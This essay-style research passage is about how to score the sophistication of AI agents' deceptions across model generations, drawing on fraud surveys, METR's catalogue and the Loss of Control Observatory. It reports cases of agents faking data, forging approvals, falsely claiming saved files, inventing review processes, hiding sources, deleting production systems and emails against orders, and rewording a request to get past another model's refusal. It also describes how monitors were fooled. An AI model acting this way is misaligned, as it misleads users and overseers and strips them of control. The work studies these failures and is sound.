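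Data on computer intrusions have the same ambiguity. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on the Google-owned security firm's investigations, gives the median time that intruders went undetected as 14 days in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to long-term espionage and operations by North Korean IT workers. Both had a median of 122 days, so a larger share of these cases raises the overall figure even if no group has become better at hiding. In *M-Trends 2026*, the firm's announcement of the report, Kutscher (2026) writes that the same rise "likely reflects growing sophistication, particularly in evading defenses". Both explanations may be partly right, but the median can't show how much each contributes. The detectors changed as well, since organisations found 52% of intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 43% the year before.

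Measuring a delay also requires a start date, which may be missing. Mandiant notes that many organisations keep logs for 90 days, while intrusions that used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. By the time anyone discovered them, the records of how they began were often gone. AI developers will face the same problem if they delete transcripts on a fixed schedule.

Discovery delays are also hard to compare between model generations. A model released six months ago can't yet have a known case that stayed hidden for a year, so the delays recorded for new models will look short. A fairer comparison would count, for every model, only the cases discovered within the same period after the deception, such as 30 days. For an agent whose whole task takes ten minutes, the delay may mostly reflect when someone next opened the file.

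How a fraud was discovered can suggest that the regular detection methods had failed. ACFE distinguishes active detection, in which the organisation is looking for fraud, from passive detection, in which the fraud surfaces without the organisation's effort, such as through an accident, a confession or a notification from the police. Of the 1,044 cases in ACFE's table of losses by detection method, 69 came to light by accident and 16 by confession. Without the accident or confession, these frauds might have continued.

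A lucky catch may reflect poor detection more than good concealment. Even a crude lie can surface only by accident if it is somewhere nobody checks. In ACFE's data, frauds found by accident had run for a median of 12 months, the same as those found by internal auditors, so the accidental finds had not stayed hidden for unusually long.

Confessions are an even weaker sign of a near-miss when they come from a model. Whether a model admits to a deception may depend on how someone asks and how its developer trained it, and a model trained to admit misconduct would confess to obvious lies as well as well-hidden ones. It could also confess to something it didn't do.

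A special investigation may uncover a deception that ordinary review would have missed, but organisations usually investigate because something serious has happened. Harmless deceptions that were just as well hidden would not get the same attention. Analysts who treat discovery by investigation as a sign that a deception almost escaped notice are therefore partly measuring its severity.

Hindsight can distort all of these signs. Once a reviewer knows that the timestamp was wrong, the error may look so obvious that the case no longer seems close. Or the reviewer may remember the discovery as lucky and exaggerate how close it was. Researchers can reduce this problem by mixing the case with honest work, giving it to several new reviewers who don't know the answer, and counting how many find the deception. If only one in ten does, the case was probably a near-miss for similar reviewers.

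### What AI incident reports could borrow from fraud surveys

ACFE's survey, published every two years since 2004, records the discovery, concealment and cost of each fraud separately. AI incident reports could do the same.

| What the fraud survey records | Finding in 2026 | Equivalent in an AI incident report |
|---|---|---|
| How the fraud came to light | Tips 43%, internal audit 15%, management review 13% | User report, monitor, reviewer, staged test, interpretability, accident or the model's own admission |
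| Time to detection | Median of 12 months | Dates of the deception and its discovery, and how often someone reviewed the work in between |
| Method of concealment | Forged physical documents in 39% of cases, no concealment in 11% | Deleted logs, altered records, false explanations or no concealment |
| Controls in place | More than half of frauds involved missing or overridden controls | Which checks ran, in which version, and what each one found |
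| Loss | Median of $104,000 | Harm, scored separately from nearness |

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for incident reports. Its aims include identifying high-risk systems and evaluating their impact. To judge how well a deception was concealed, analysts need to know which detectors examined the case and missed it before another caught it.

Reports should also name the detector precisely, because a broad category can hide changes. Tips exposed 42% of frauds in the 2022 edition of ACFE's survey and 43% in both ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) and the 2026 edition, even though whistleblowers moved away from telephone hotlines and towards online forms over that period. Similarly, a developer could attribute half of its cases to "monitoring" every year while replacing the monitor each time.

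For its fraud survey, ACFE asked each examiner for the largest case they had investigated since January 2024, and it accepted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible. Because losses grow with time, choosing the largest cases probably favours frauds that stayed hidden for longer. AI developers would introduce a similar bias if they published only their most striking incidents. A log of every caught case, or a random sample of them, would better show how many were near-misses.

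## What makes a deception sophisticated, and how two catalogues score it

To sort caught cases into tiers, scorers need a definition of sophistication that gives the same result whoever applies it. The working definition, which covers planning, tailoring to the overseer and upkeep of a false account, is too loose for that. One scorer may give most weight to how long a lie lasted, and another to how carefully it was planned.

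Two public catalogues grade incidents involving AI agents. One is compiled by METR and the other, the Loss of Control Observatory, by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London policy institute. Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre published the Observatory's method and first results. Both catalogues measure something close to sophistication, but METR's scale mixes it with how hard a case is to detect, and the Observatory's mixes it with how good the evidence is.

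### Five parts of sophistication

Maintaining a false account involves keeping it consistent, dealing with evidence that contradicts it, and holding to it under questioning. Together with planning and tailoring, these make five parts, each of which a scorer can mark from 0 to 2. The overseer is whoever might check the agent's work, whether a user, a reviewer or another model. The scale below is an illustration, not an established standard.

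| Part | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps planned | One false statement or omission | Several acts that support the same false belief, each in response to events | Acts prepared before a check takes place |
| Tailoring to the overseer | Would be the same for anyone | Fits what the overseer asked or hoped for | Uses what this overseer knows, doubts or is likely to check |
| Consistency of the false account | Conflicts with itself or with something in plain view | Holds together within the conversation | Also agrees with outside records the overseer could consult |
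| Handling of evidence | Leaves it alone | Withholds or mislabels it | Deletes, alters or forges it |
| Persistence under questioning | Admits the deception when asked | Repeats the claim | Changes the account to meet the new doubt |

The planning score depends on whether the agent prepared the deception in advance, not on how many steps it took. In one of the Observatory's cases, a coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault in a dashboard, then faked data to make the fix appear to work. It said it did this "so you'd stop being angry". The case scores 1 because the agent faked the data in response to the user's complaints. It would have scored 2 if the agent had prepared the data beforehand.

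An attempt is well tailored if it would fail, or make no sense, with a different overseer. When Google's Gemini refused to transcribe a YouTube video, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code rewrote the request as a service for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied. The new wording addressed Gemini's objection. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), an article on the Observatory's later findings, mentions systems that copied their users' writing style to give themselves permission to act.

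Scorers should mark what the agent did to the evidence, not whether it worked, because a score based on success would measure concealment. An agent that forges a log with the wrong timestamp scores 2 for handling evidence even if a reviewer spots the error at once.

Persistence needs a further entry, "not tested", for cases where nobody questioned the agent. A monitor that reads logs may expose a lie before any user asks about it. If scorers gave such cases a 0, better monitoring would make deceptions seem less persistent.

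Detail alone does not raise a deception's score on the scale. A human fraudster has to work to invent ticket numbers, dates and profit figures, but a language model can produce them as easily as any other text. One AI system in the Observatory's collection invented win rates, profit and loss figures and dates for trading-strategy tests it had never run. These details would count towards sophistication only if they served a purpose, for example if the dates matched days when the user knew the system had been running.

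### Harm, overreach, duration and ability

Some of the most harmful incidents in the Observatory's data involve little or no deception. In one, Claude Code ran a command that destroyed an entire production system, including 2.5 years of students' submissions, but the paper's account includes no attempt to mislead anyone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues score harm separately, mainly by the effort needed to put things right, on a scale from no consequences to global and irrecoverable ones.

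Overreach, meaning how far an agent goes beyond what its user intended, can also be extreme without any deception. An agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, openly deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. Eastern Eye describes another OpenClaw agent that took someone off the waiting list for a popular gym class so that its user could have the place. The user apparently didn't know, but acting without telling anyone isn't necessarily an attempt to hide the action.

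How long a deception lasts mostly depends on how long it takes someone to check. An agent running the Chinese model Kimi pretended for seven hours to be Claude Opus, the model its user had asked for, and made up stories to support the claim. The pretence might have lasted ten minutes with a suspicious user or a month with a trusting one.

A model's general ability isn't a good substitute either. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at leading AI companies can complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, where progress is easy to verify. They did significantly worse on tasks that called for stealth, strategic judgement or modelling an adversary. A scorer who knows a case involves a stronger model may still expect a cleverer deception and find one, so hiding the model's name is safer.

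### The definition applied to hard cases

Over several months, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, told a user about a review process for users' edits to Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia. It invented review queues, ticket numbers, waiting times of 48 to 72 hours and channels to human teams. No such process existed, or at least Grok had no access to one. When the user confronted it, Grok admitted to sustained misrepresentation.

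This deception is one of the longest in the collection, but it is fairly simple. Each reply extended the last, and nothing in the paper's summary suggests that Grok prepared for a check or altered any record. The ticket numbers existed only in its messages. The deception scores 1 for planning, tailoring and consistency, and 0 for evidence and persistence.

The matplotlib case was far more elaborate. Matplotlib is a Python library with about 130 million downloads a month. An agent with its own account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, proposed a change to the library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post that named the maintainer and accused him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". It aimed several steps at one person to get its code accepted. The incident scored 8 out of 9, the highest in Shaffer Shane and colleagues' data.

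However, the agent ran its shaming campaign openly, in a public blog post, so the campaign isn't a deception attempt unless the agent knew its accusations were false. It is a case of overreach and pressure, and the five-part scale doesn't apply. Some posts about the incident emphasised that the agent had resubmitted its code under a different persona. If it did so to hide that both submissions came from the same agent, that step was a deception, and scorers should mark it separately from the rest of the campaign.

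Gemini's deception was much shorter than either of these. It had stored information about a user's experience with Alembic, a tool for managing database changes, and wrote "Since you've worked with Alembic" in a reply. When the user asked how it knew, Gemini planned in its written reasoning to conceal the source, then claimed that it had made a logical inference. The episode may have taken two messages, but the cover story explained away the exact remark that had made the user suspicious.

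The table compares the Grok and Gemini cases with two others. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 claimed to have saved files to disk, and confirmed it twice when asked to verify, but the files existed only in its working memory. In the other, Claude generated a message approving a website's deployment, deployed the site, and then claimed the user had written the message.

| Case | Steps planned | Tailoring | Consistency | Evidence | Persistence |
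|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and the unsaved files | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grok and the review queues | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude and the forged approval | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini and the stored information | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The paper describes each case in only a sentence or two, so a scorer with the full transcript might change some of these marks. The totals are 1, 3, 5 and 7 out of 10, which puts the two-message lie above the one that lasted for months.

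Analysts can turn totals into tiers by fixing cut-off points in advance, but they should also keep the separate marks. If a later generation of models forges less evidence but tailors its lies more closely, the total might not change. That shift could still matter a great deal for detection, because a reviewer can find a forged file more easily than a well-chosen explanation.

### METR's catalogue and its four tiers

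METR scores overreach and deception on separate axes, so a case such as the matplotlib blog post does not count as a sophisticated lie. The deception axis covers the steps an agent took to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to users, discouraging them from investigating a falsehood, erasing evidence and choosing less noticeable methods.

Each axis has four tiers, based on how much oversight someone would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within the bounds of the task. Agents that subverted routine security or monitoring rank higher, and those that could resist an active human investigation or a shutdown attempt rank in the top tier. Claude Opus 4.7 then grades each incident within its tier. It scores overreach by how hard it would have been for a human to do the same, and deception by how hard the incident would have been to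 discover reliably.

On these axes, 25 of the 44 incidents involve both overreach and deception, but only five could have fooled a user who looked more closely, and none effectively disabled monitors or erased logs.

| Source of the incidents | Number | How they entered the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own tests of what models can do | 18 | METR picked the "most interesting" after a quick review of cheating incidents |
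| Anthropic's reports on its models (system cards) | 21 | An AI agent searched public documents, and METR kept every incident with enough detail |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | As above |
| Companies that took part in METR's risk assessment | 2 | The companies shared them anonymously |

METR found more than 100 solutions in its own tests that involved cheating, so the 18 incidents are a small selection. A reviewer looking for interesting cases will probably skip yet another simple false claim and keep an unusual cover-up. The figure of 25 out of 44 therefore doesn't estimate how often misbehaving agents deceive. The 21 cases from Anthropic also reflect how much that company publishes, and publishers' choices of which cases to report can alone change the mix of caught cases.

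METR left out evaluations designed to elicit misaligned behaviour, and it believes most of the 24 public incidents happened during real use. This makes the catalogue more relevant to everyday deception than a set of staged tests. But the public accounts often contain very little information, and a grader can't mark a step they omit. Seven of the incidents involve Claude Opus 4.7, the model that did the grading.

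### Tiers defined by how hard a case is to catch

Scoring is circular when a tier is defined by the oversight needed to catch an agent. If the top tier contains only deceptions that ordinary oversight misses, a catalogue of cases found by ordinary oversight will have almost nothing in that tier, however often agents deceive in this way.

Suppose agents make 100 attempts in each of four tiers, and the tiers are drawn so that detectors catch 90%, 50%, 10% and 1% of the attempts, from the bottom tier to the top. The catalogue would contain 90, 50, 10 and 1 cases. Now suppose 50 attempts move from the bottom tier to the top. The expected numbers of cases become 45, 50, 10 and 1.5, so a 50% increase in top-tier attempts adds, on average, only half a top-tier case to the catalogue.

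The likelihood-ratio argument still holds on such a scale as long as the detectors don't change. The ratio of top-tier to bottom-tier attempts has tripled, from 100/100 to 150/50, and so has the ratio among caught cases, from 1/90 to 1.5/45. But an estimate that depends on a single case is very unreliable. Analysts would learn more from the fall in caught bottom-tier cases, though that could equally come from training that removed crude lies.

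The definition also makes one of the premises impossible to test. If "elaborate" means "hard to catch", then detectors catch crude attempts more often than elaborate ones by definition.

A third difficulty is that the same act can drop to a lower tier when oversight improves. If a developer starts keeping backup logs that its agents can't reach, deleting the main log no longer hides anything, so its tier falls. On the five-part scale, the deletion would still score 2 for handling evidence.

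METR's tiers avoid part of this problem because they depend on the oversight needed to catch an incident, not on what actually exposed it. In its own tests, METR can read transcripts that an ordinary user would never open, so it can find deceptions that would have fooled the user. The five cases that could have survived closer review show that the catalogue can include some incidents from the upper part of the scale. But an agent that wiped its logs without trace would leave nothing to catalogue, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

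Some evidence from outside the catalogue suggests that the gap at the top is partly real. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's working notes. Current models do hard tasks by writing out their reasoning, which a monitor can read, so METR concludes that disabling or fooling monitors would be very hard for these models.

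METR's deception tiers are therefore better for judging how close a case came to escaping notice. A deception can reach a high tier because it was elaborate, or because it was a simple lie about something people would check only in an investigation.

### The Observatory's nine-point score

The Observatory starts with public posts on X. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched for posts that mentioned an AI system, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. The search returned 3,391,950 posts between October 2025 and March 2026. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline posts, cut these to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each post from 0 to 9, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt.

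Of the posts scored, 895 received at least 5. Many described the same event as another post, and 112 were about a single case in which an OpenClaw agent deleted emails. After merging duplicates, Shaffer Shane and colleagues had 698 incidents.

| Score | What it requires, in brief | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence, but partial, of minor behaviour or of doubtful credibility | 516 | 73.9% |
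| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 | 21.8% |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of significant misalignment or notable covertness | 29 | 4.2% |
| 8 | The same, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 | 0.1% |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious behaviour that is clearly strategic and covert | 0 | 0% |

The rubric in the paper's appendix defines the score as the "strength and credibility of the evidence" that scheming or related behaviour occurred, so a low score does not mean that a deception was crude. Under the prompt given to the scoring model, a well-documented minor incident should score higher than a dramatic claim without evidence, and a post with no transcript should score 0.

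These rules are sensible for filtering out hoaxes and misunderstandings, but the score they produce can change for reasons unrelated to sophistication. The same lie might score 5 if a user posts a cropped screenshot and 6 if the user posts the whole conversation. If people on X learn to post fuller evidence, the average score will rise even if the models don't change.

Better concealment can also lower the score. An agent that deletes its log or gives a plausible innocent explanation leaves weaker evidence. Under the prompt, doubtful cases count as ordinary errors, which score below 5, so a well-hidden deception may not be counted as an incident.

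The score also covers behaviour that isn't deceptive, so not all 698 incidents are deceptions. An incident can reach 7 through misalignment alone, and the matplotlib agent reached 8 largely through things it did openly. Under the grading prompt, a score of 9 should be "extremely rare", which partly explains why the top tier is empty.

Better data for the argument about caught cases may already exist. The published table gives only the combined score, but the same prompt has Claude Opus 4.6 rate covertness, misalignment and harm separately and record what kind of evidence each post contains. Researchers could compare covertness ratings month by month among posts with a full transcript, which would hold the quality of evidence roughly constant.

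### How far the scorers agree

To test the scoring, Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose 52 posts, some with scheming-related behaviour and some without. Two expert reviewers scored each one. Their agreement was 0.70 on quadratic weighted kappa, a measure in which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the scores) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

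Because the differences are squared, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. The researchers then gave each post a consensus score, usually the average of the two reviewers' scores, and compared it with the scores from nine language models, each run three times. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 0.77, and gave nearly the same scores on each run.

According to the paper, the model's agreement with humans exceeded the agreement between humans. But the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the model was compared with an average of two reviewers, which contains less random error than either reviewer alone and is therefore easier to agree with. The researchers also picked the best of nine models using the same 52 posts on which they reported its agreement, so some of its lead may be luck.

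A more serious limit is that the test mixed relevant and irrelevant posts. Suppose two reviewers both give 0 to the same half of the posts, and each tosses a coin to choose between 5 and 6 for every other post. They differ by one point on a quarter of all posts, so the average squared difference is 0.25. The difference expected by chance is about 15.4, because it includes many pairs of 0 with 5 or 6. Kappa is then 1 − 0.25/15.4, or about 0.98, even though neither reviewer can tell a 5 from a 6.

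The real reviewers' figure of 0.70 means that they disagreed more than this overall, but it doesn't show which scores they disagreed on. The argument about caught cases depends on differences among the incidents that score 5 or more, and the published figures don't include agreement within that group. Graders can also change between rounds, so later comparisons need anchor cases that each new grader scores again.

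### The July 2026 figures

The Observatory has kept counting incidents since the paper. *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, cites a report that the Centre released on 28 August. It gives 306 incidents in July, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 so far in 2026. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) describes July as a record.

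The paper had already counted 319 incidents in the 32 days from 9 February to 12 March, compared with 306 in the 31 days of July. The daily rates are almost the same, at 10.0 and 9.9.

July could still be the highest calendar month, because the earlier period straddles two months and its 319 incidents may be split between them. Subtracting June and July from the year's total leaves at most 1,200 incidents for January to May, an average of at most 240 a month. The "record" and the earlier 319 can therefore both be right, but they don't show growth between March and July. Incidents nearly doubled from June to July mostly because June was so low, at 5.3 a day.

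The Observatory's most relevant claim about sophistication, as reported by Eastern Eye, is that a growing proportion of incidents rank as higher severity because of the degree of deception or misalignment involved, although most caused no significant real-world harm. If concealment is improving, the argument about caught cases implies a trend in this direction. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), a summary labelled as AI-generated, describes the trend as "worsening deception and misalignment", which is a claim about AI systems rather than about reported incidents.

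The press accounts give no proportions, and they don't separate deception from misalignment. If the severity classes come from the nine-point score, better evidence could also have raised them. Most of this year's cases came from software developers who posted about their own work. A shift towards longer agent tasks among those developers would change the cases even if the AI systems had become no better at hiding their behaviour. Monthly figures for covertness alone would support the claim better.

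### Anecdotes and intent

Some researchers doubt that cases like these show deception at all. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned more than 100 signs, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers collected such examples without asking how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

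Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute see a similar reliance on striking examples in the study of AI. In a well-known story from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model pretended to be blind so that a worker hired through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, would solve a test meant to keep out bots. Retellings often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit, and that a researcher operated the browser because the model couldn't.

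They also object to words such as "pretending" and "willing", which attribute beliefs and desires to a system without evidence for them. They argue that an agent deceives only if it misleads someone while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. A model that confidently repeats its own error doesn't meet this condition.

The objection applies to both catalogues. METR's search for the "most interesting" incidents resembles the ape researchers' notes on the most impressive signs, and X users caption their screenshots with words like "lies". Even the forged approval has a mundane explanation. Language models sometimes continue past the end of their own message and write what the user might say next. If Claude did this and then mistook the text for a real instruction, both the forgery and the later denial were errors, and the case shouldn't be scored for sophistication.

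A rubric based on behaviour can solve part of this problem. Scorers don't need to decide what an agent wanted in order to record that it deleted a file, gave two incompatible explanations or changed its story after a question. They can also require evidence that the accurate information was available to the agent. If a log shows that the agent ran the tests, received a list of failures and reported that every test had passed, missing information can't explain the false report, though a failure to process the list might.

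Evidence from written reasoning needs more care. The Gemini case depends on a plan to conceal the source, which the model stated in its reasoning. Summerfield and colleagues regard such text as suggestive but not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues give the same warning about their own data. Scorers can therefore mark each case twice, once with the reasoning and once from actions and messages alone. Without the reasoning, Gemini's answer is a doubtful explanation that might have been a mistake, and the case loses most of its seven points.

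Scoring single cases against a rubric, however carefully, cannot supply the comparison that Terrace made. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One bad call could be an error or an attempt to cheat, and only a pattern of calls can show which. For an AI agent, researchers could run the same task many times and vary whether a false report would make the agent's work look better. False reports that appear mainly when they help the agent are hard to explain as random errors. Shaffer Shane and colleagues likewise propose using their incidents as a source of hypotheses for controlled experiments.

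The Observatory's cases avoid one weakness of the experiments that Summerfield and colleagues criticise, because they arose in ordinary use rather than in fictional scenarios built to provoke misconduct. Comparisons over time can also tolerate some overattribution of intent, provided that scorers overattribute equally for every generation of models, but they may not. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that a mundane explanation becomes less plausible for some behaviours as models get better at complex tasks. A scorer who would have dismissed an older model's false report as confusion may call the same report from a newer model deception, and the score would rise although the behaviour had not changed.

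## Scoring sophistication consistently across model generations

A scale has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way wherever and whenever people apply it. Researchers can compare caught cases across model generations only if a score of 3 on the five-part scale means the same thing for a 2024 chatbot as for a 2026 agent. Otherwise the average score can rise because the scoring changed, even if the deceptions were no more sophisticated.

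Psychologists check for invariance at three increasingly strict levels, as in *Measurement invariance of the strengths and difficulties questionnaire across socioeconomic status*, a study of a questionnaire on children's mental health. Configural invariance means that the questions fall into the same groups in every population. Metric invariance also requires each question to be as closely tied to the underlying trait in one population as in another. Scalar invariance also requires people with the same underlying difficulties to get the same scores whichever population they belong to, so that a difference in average scores reflects a real difference. A deception scale lacks scalar invariance if a forged log is scored 2 in a chatbot's transcript and 1 in an agent's.

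*Position* (2025), a paper on using human tests for AI, argues that researchers can't assume invariance even between two language models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees on different data.

### How scores drift

A scorer who first saw a forged log in 2024 might have given it full marks for handling evidence. After the scorer has seen a hundred forged logs, the same act may seem routine and get a 1. Rising expectations would then hide a real increase in sophistication. Expecting newer models to be more cunning can instead create a false increase.

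Standards can also shift when examples become rarer. Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, asked 138 students whether each of 240 statements described part of a mental illness. For about half the students, the share of statements that clearly did so fell from a third to about 4%. These students became more likely to count ambiguous statements as illness, though the effect was small. If obvious lies become rare, reviewers might start to record trivial exaggerations as deception attempts, which would add crude cases and lower the average sophistication score.

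The effect can also run the other way. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for cancerous blood cells, notes that observers are typically more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, and that feedback on accuracy can change the direction of this effect. Researchers therefore have to measure the drift because they can't assume its direction.

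Longer transcripts can also make planning seem more common than it is. Suppose one step in every hundred looks like preparation for a check by coincidence, such as an agent making a spare copy of a log. A ten-message chat would contain such a step about 10% of the time, and a 400-step agent log about 98% of the time. A scorer looking for planning would see signs of it in nearly every agent log, even if agents planned their deceptions no more than chatbots did.

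The length of a record also depends on its format. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that a shared link to a chatbot conversation gives a much longer record than a screenshot, but a screenshot can capture an agent working outside a chat window.

### When a new model does the grading

METR and the Observatory both use AI graders, and developers often replace their models. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models grade 977 practice essays for a Brazilian school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' scores all correlated about equally well with human marks (0.47 to 0.56), but the harshest model's average was 219 points below the most generous model's. Correlation doesn't measure this difference, because taking 100 points off every essay leaves the correlation unchanged.

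Five of the comparisons were between an older grader and a newer one from the same company. The average mark changed in all five, rising in some and falling in others.

| Change of grader | Average change in marks for the same essays |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
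| Meta Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

Averaging repeated marks from the same grader made them more stable but not more accurate. The shifts may be larger or smaller for deception transcripts than for essays, but they show how much a routine upgrade can change scores.

The average doesn't capture every kind of change. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested upgrades in three families of open models, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, on a fixed set of machine-learning research proposals. They distinguish three failures:

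- The origin of the scale moves, so every case gains or loses about the same amount. Qwen 3.6 was more generous than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations, and this was mostly a change of origin.
- The order of the cases changes. A new grader might give more weight to forged evidence and less to tailoring, so that two deceptions swap places. No adjustment of the old scores can restore the right order.
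- The scale loses resolution. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each proposal.

The last failure would be easy to miss in deception scoring. A grader could describe every deceptive step correctly but still give almost every case a 5, and anyone who read only its comments would think it was working.

Newer graders aren't reliably better either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that only one of the upgrades they compared, from a very small Qwen3 model to a slightly larger one, robustly improved accuracy. But researchers can't always keep the old grader. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that providers may retire or update models without notice, and Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

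### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers have a method for comparing people who use the same scale differently. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, describe a survey that asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexican respondents. Yet Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in an election that observers widely declared free and fair, and nothing similar had happened in China.

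Respondents also rated five invented people, all without clean drinking water, on the same scale. Alison and her neighbours supported an opposition candidate who was about to win, while Moses couldn't vote and suffered in silence. Everyone rated the same descriptions, so differences in the ratings showed how people used the scale differently. King and colleagues then compared each respondent's self-rating with their ratings of the invented people. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated themselves below Moses, and the corrected ranking put Mexico ahead of China.

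*Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, reports that Slovak respondents rated their own eyesight worse than Chinese respondents rated theirs, but performed better on an eye chart. After the correction, the survey gave the same ranking as the chart.

Anchor cases work like these vignettes, with graders in place of survey respondents. Suppose an old grader gives three anchor cases 2, 4 and 7 points out of 10, and its replacement gives them 3, 6 and 8. The old grader scored a 2024 case at 5, and the new grader scores a 2026 case at 5. Measured against the anchors, the 2026 case is less sophisticated despite the equal scores, because it falls between the bottom and middle anchors, while the 2024 case falls between the middle and top ones.

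King and colleagues turn such comparisons into a new scale. With three anchors, a case scores 1 if it falls below the lowest, 2 if it ties with the lowest, 3 if it falls between the lowest and the middle one, and so on up to 7 if it falls above the highest. The 2024 case scores 5 and the 2026 case scores 3.

The method depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that each grader uses the scale the same way for anchors and new cases. An AI grader might violate this if its training data included a well-known anchor and the anchor's published score. The second, vignette equivalence, is that all graders understand each anchor the same way. This could fail if a later reviewer doesn't know the software in an old transcript and misses why a trick worked.

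### A scoring protocol

The following steps deal with the sources of drift described above.

1. Freeze the rubric, including the cut-offs between tiers and, for an AI grader, the prompt, the model version and the settings. Small changes of wording matter. To imitate an unannounced change of scoring policy, *Who Drifted* (2026) added a sentence telling the grader to be strict and to choose the lower score when torn between two. The Observatory's prompt has a similar instruction, and removing it between rounds could raise the scores. If a new kind of deception makes a revision necessary, scorers should apply the new rubric to the old cases too.

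2. Hide the model's name and the date. Version numbers, dated file names and users' captions also have to go. The writing style may still give the model away, so researchers can ask scorers to guess each case's generation. If they guess well, the blinding has failed.

3. Cut the evidence to a common format, for example the false statement with ten messages before it and ten after. This may remove real planning from a long agent task, so scorers should also mark the full record. The gap between the two marks shows how much of a rise depends on longer transcripts.

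4. Mix old and new cases in random order. If scorers have become harder to impress, this will then affect both generations. An AI grader should see each case in a separate session and mark each of the five parts in a separate request. In Sunkavalli's test with six cheaper graders, separate requests roughly halved the halo effect, in which an overall impression colours every mark.

5. Rescore the anchor cases in every round. *Anchoring Vignettes* recommends spacing anchors across the scale, with more of them where precision matters most, such as near the boundary between tiers 2 and 3. In Sunkavalli's data, rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes of grader, but the smallest needed about 100. Some anchors should be ordinary cases. Gemma 4 looked stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on a set that included purpose-built anchors, but by only 0.11 on a wider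 pool.

6. Have old and new graders score the same cases for at least one round, before the old grader becomes unavailable. Zhang and Yang propose about 200 test gradings to diagnose the change. If the new grader has lost resolution, researchers should reject it. If it orders cases differently, they should rescore the old cases with it. If only the origin has moved, they can adjust the scores. When Sunkavalli adjusted each version using 100 human-marked essays, the false 133-point drop between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 disappeared on average, with an error of up to about 13 points in most trials.

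7. Publish the disagreements, with every scorer's marks for every part. Readers could then check whether scorers treat generations differently. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, matches models on their overall ability to refuse harmful requests and then looks for differences between developers on single questions. Analysts of deception could similarly match cases on four of the five parts and compare the marks for the fifth. If newer models consistently get more for planning than older ones with the same marks elsewhere, scorers may be applying a different standard, or planning may really have grown faster than the rest. Reviewing those cases without names or dates would help to tell which.

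### Graders from the same family as the model

Claude Opus 4.7 scored all of METR's incidents, nearly half of which came from Anthropic's reports on Claude models. Several studies have found that AI graders favour output from models that share their developer or product line. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this on programming tasks with objectively correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to wrongly pass code that had failed a test when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. For GPT-5 the ratio was about 20, though GPT-5 made few errors overall.

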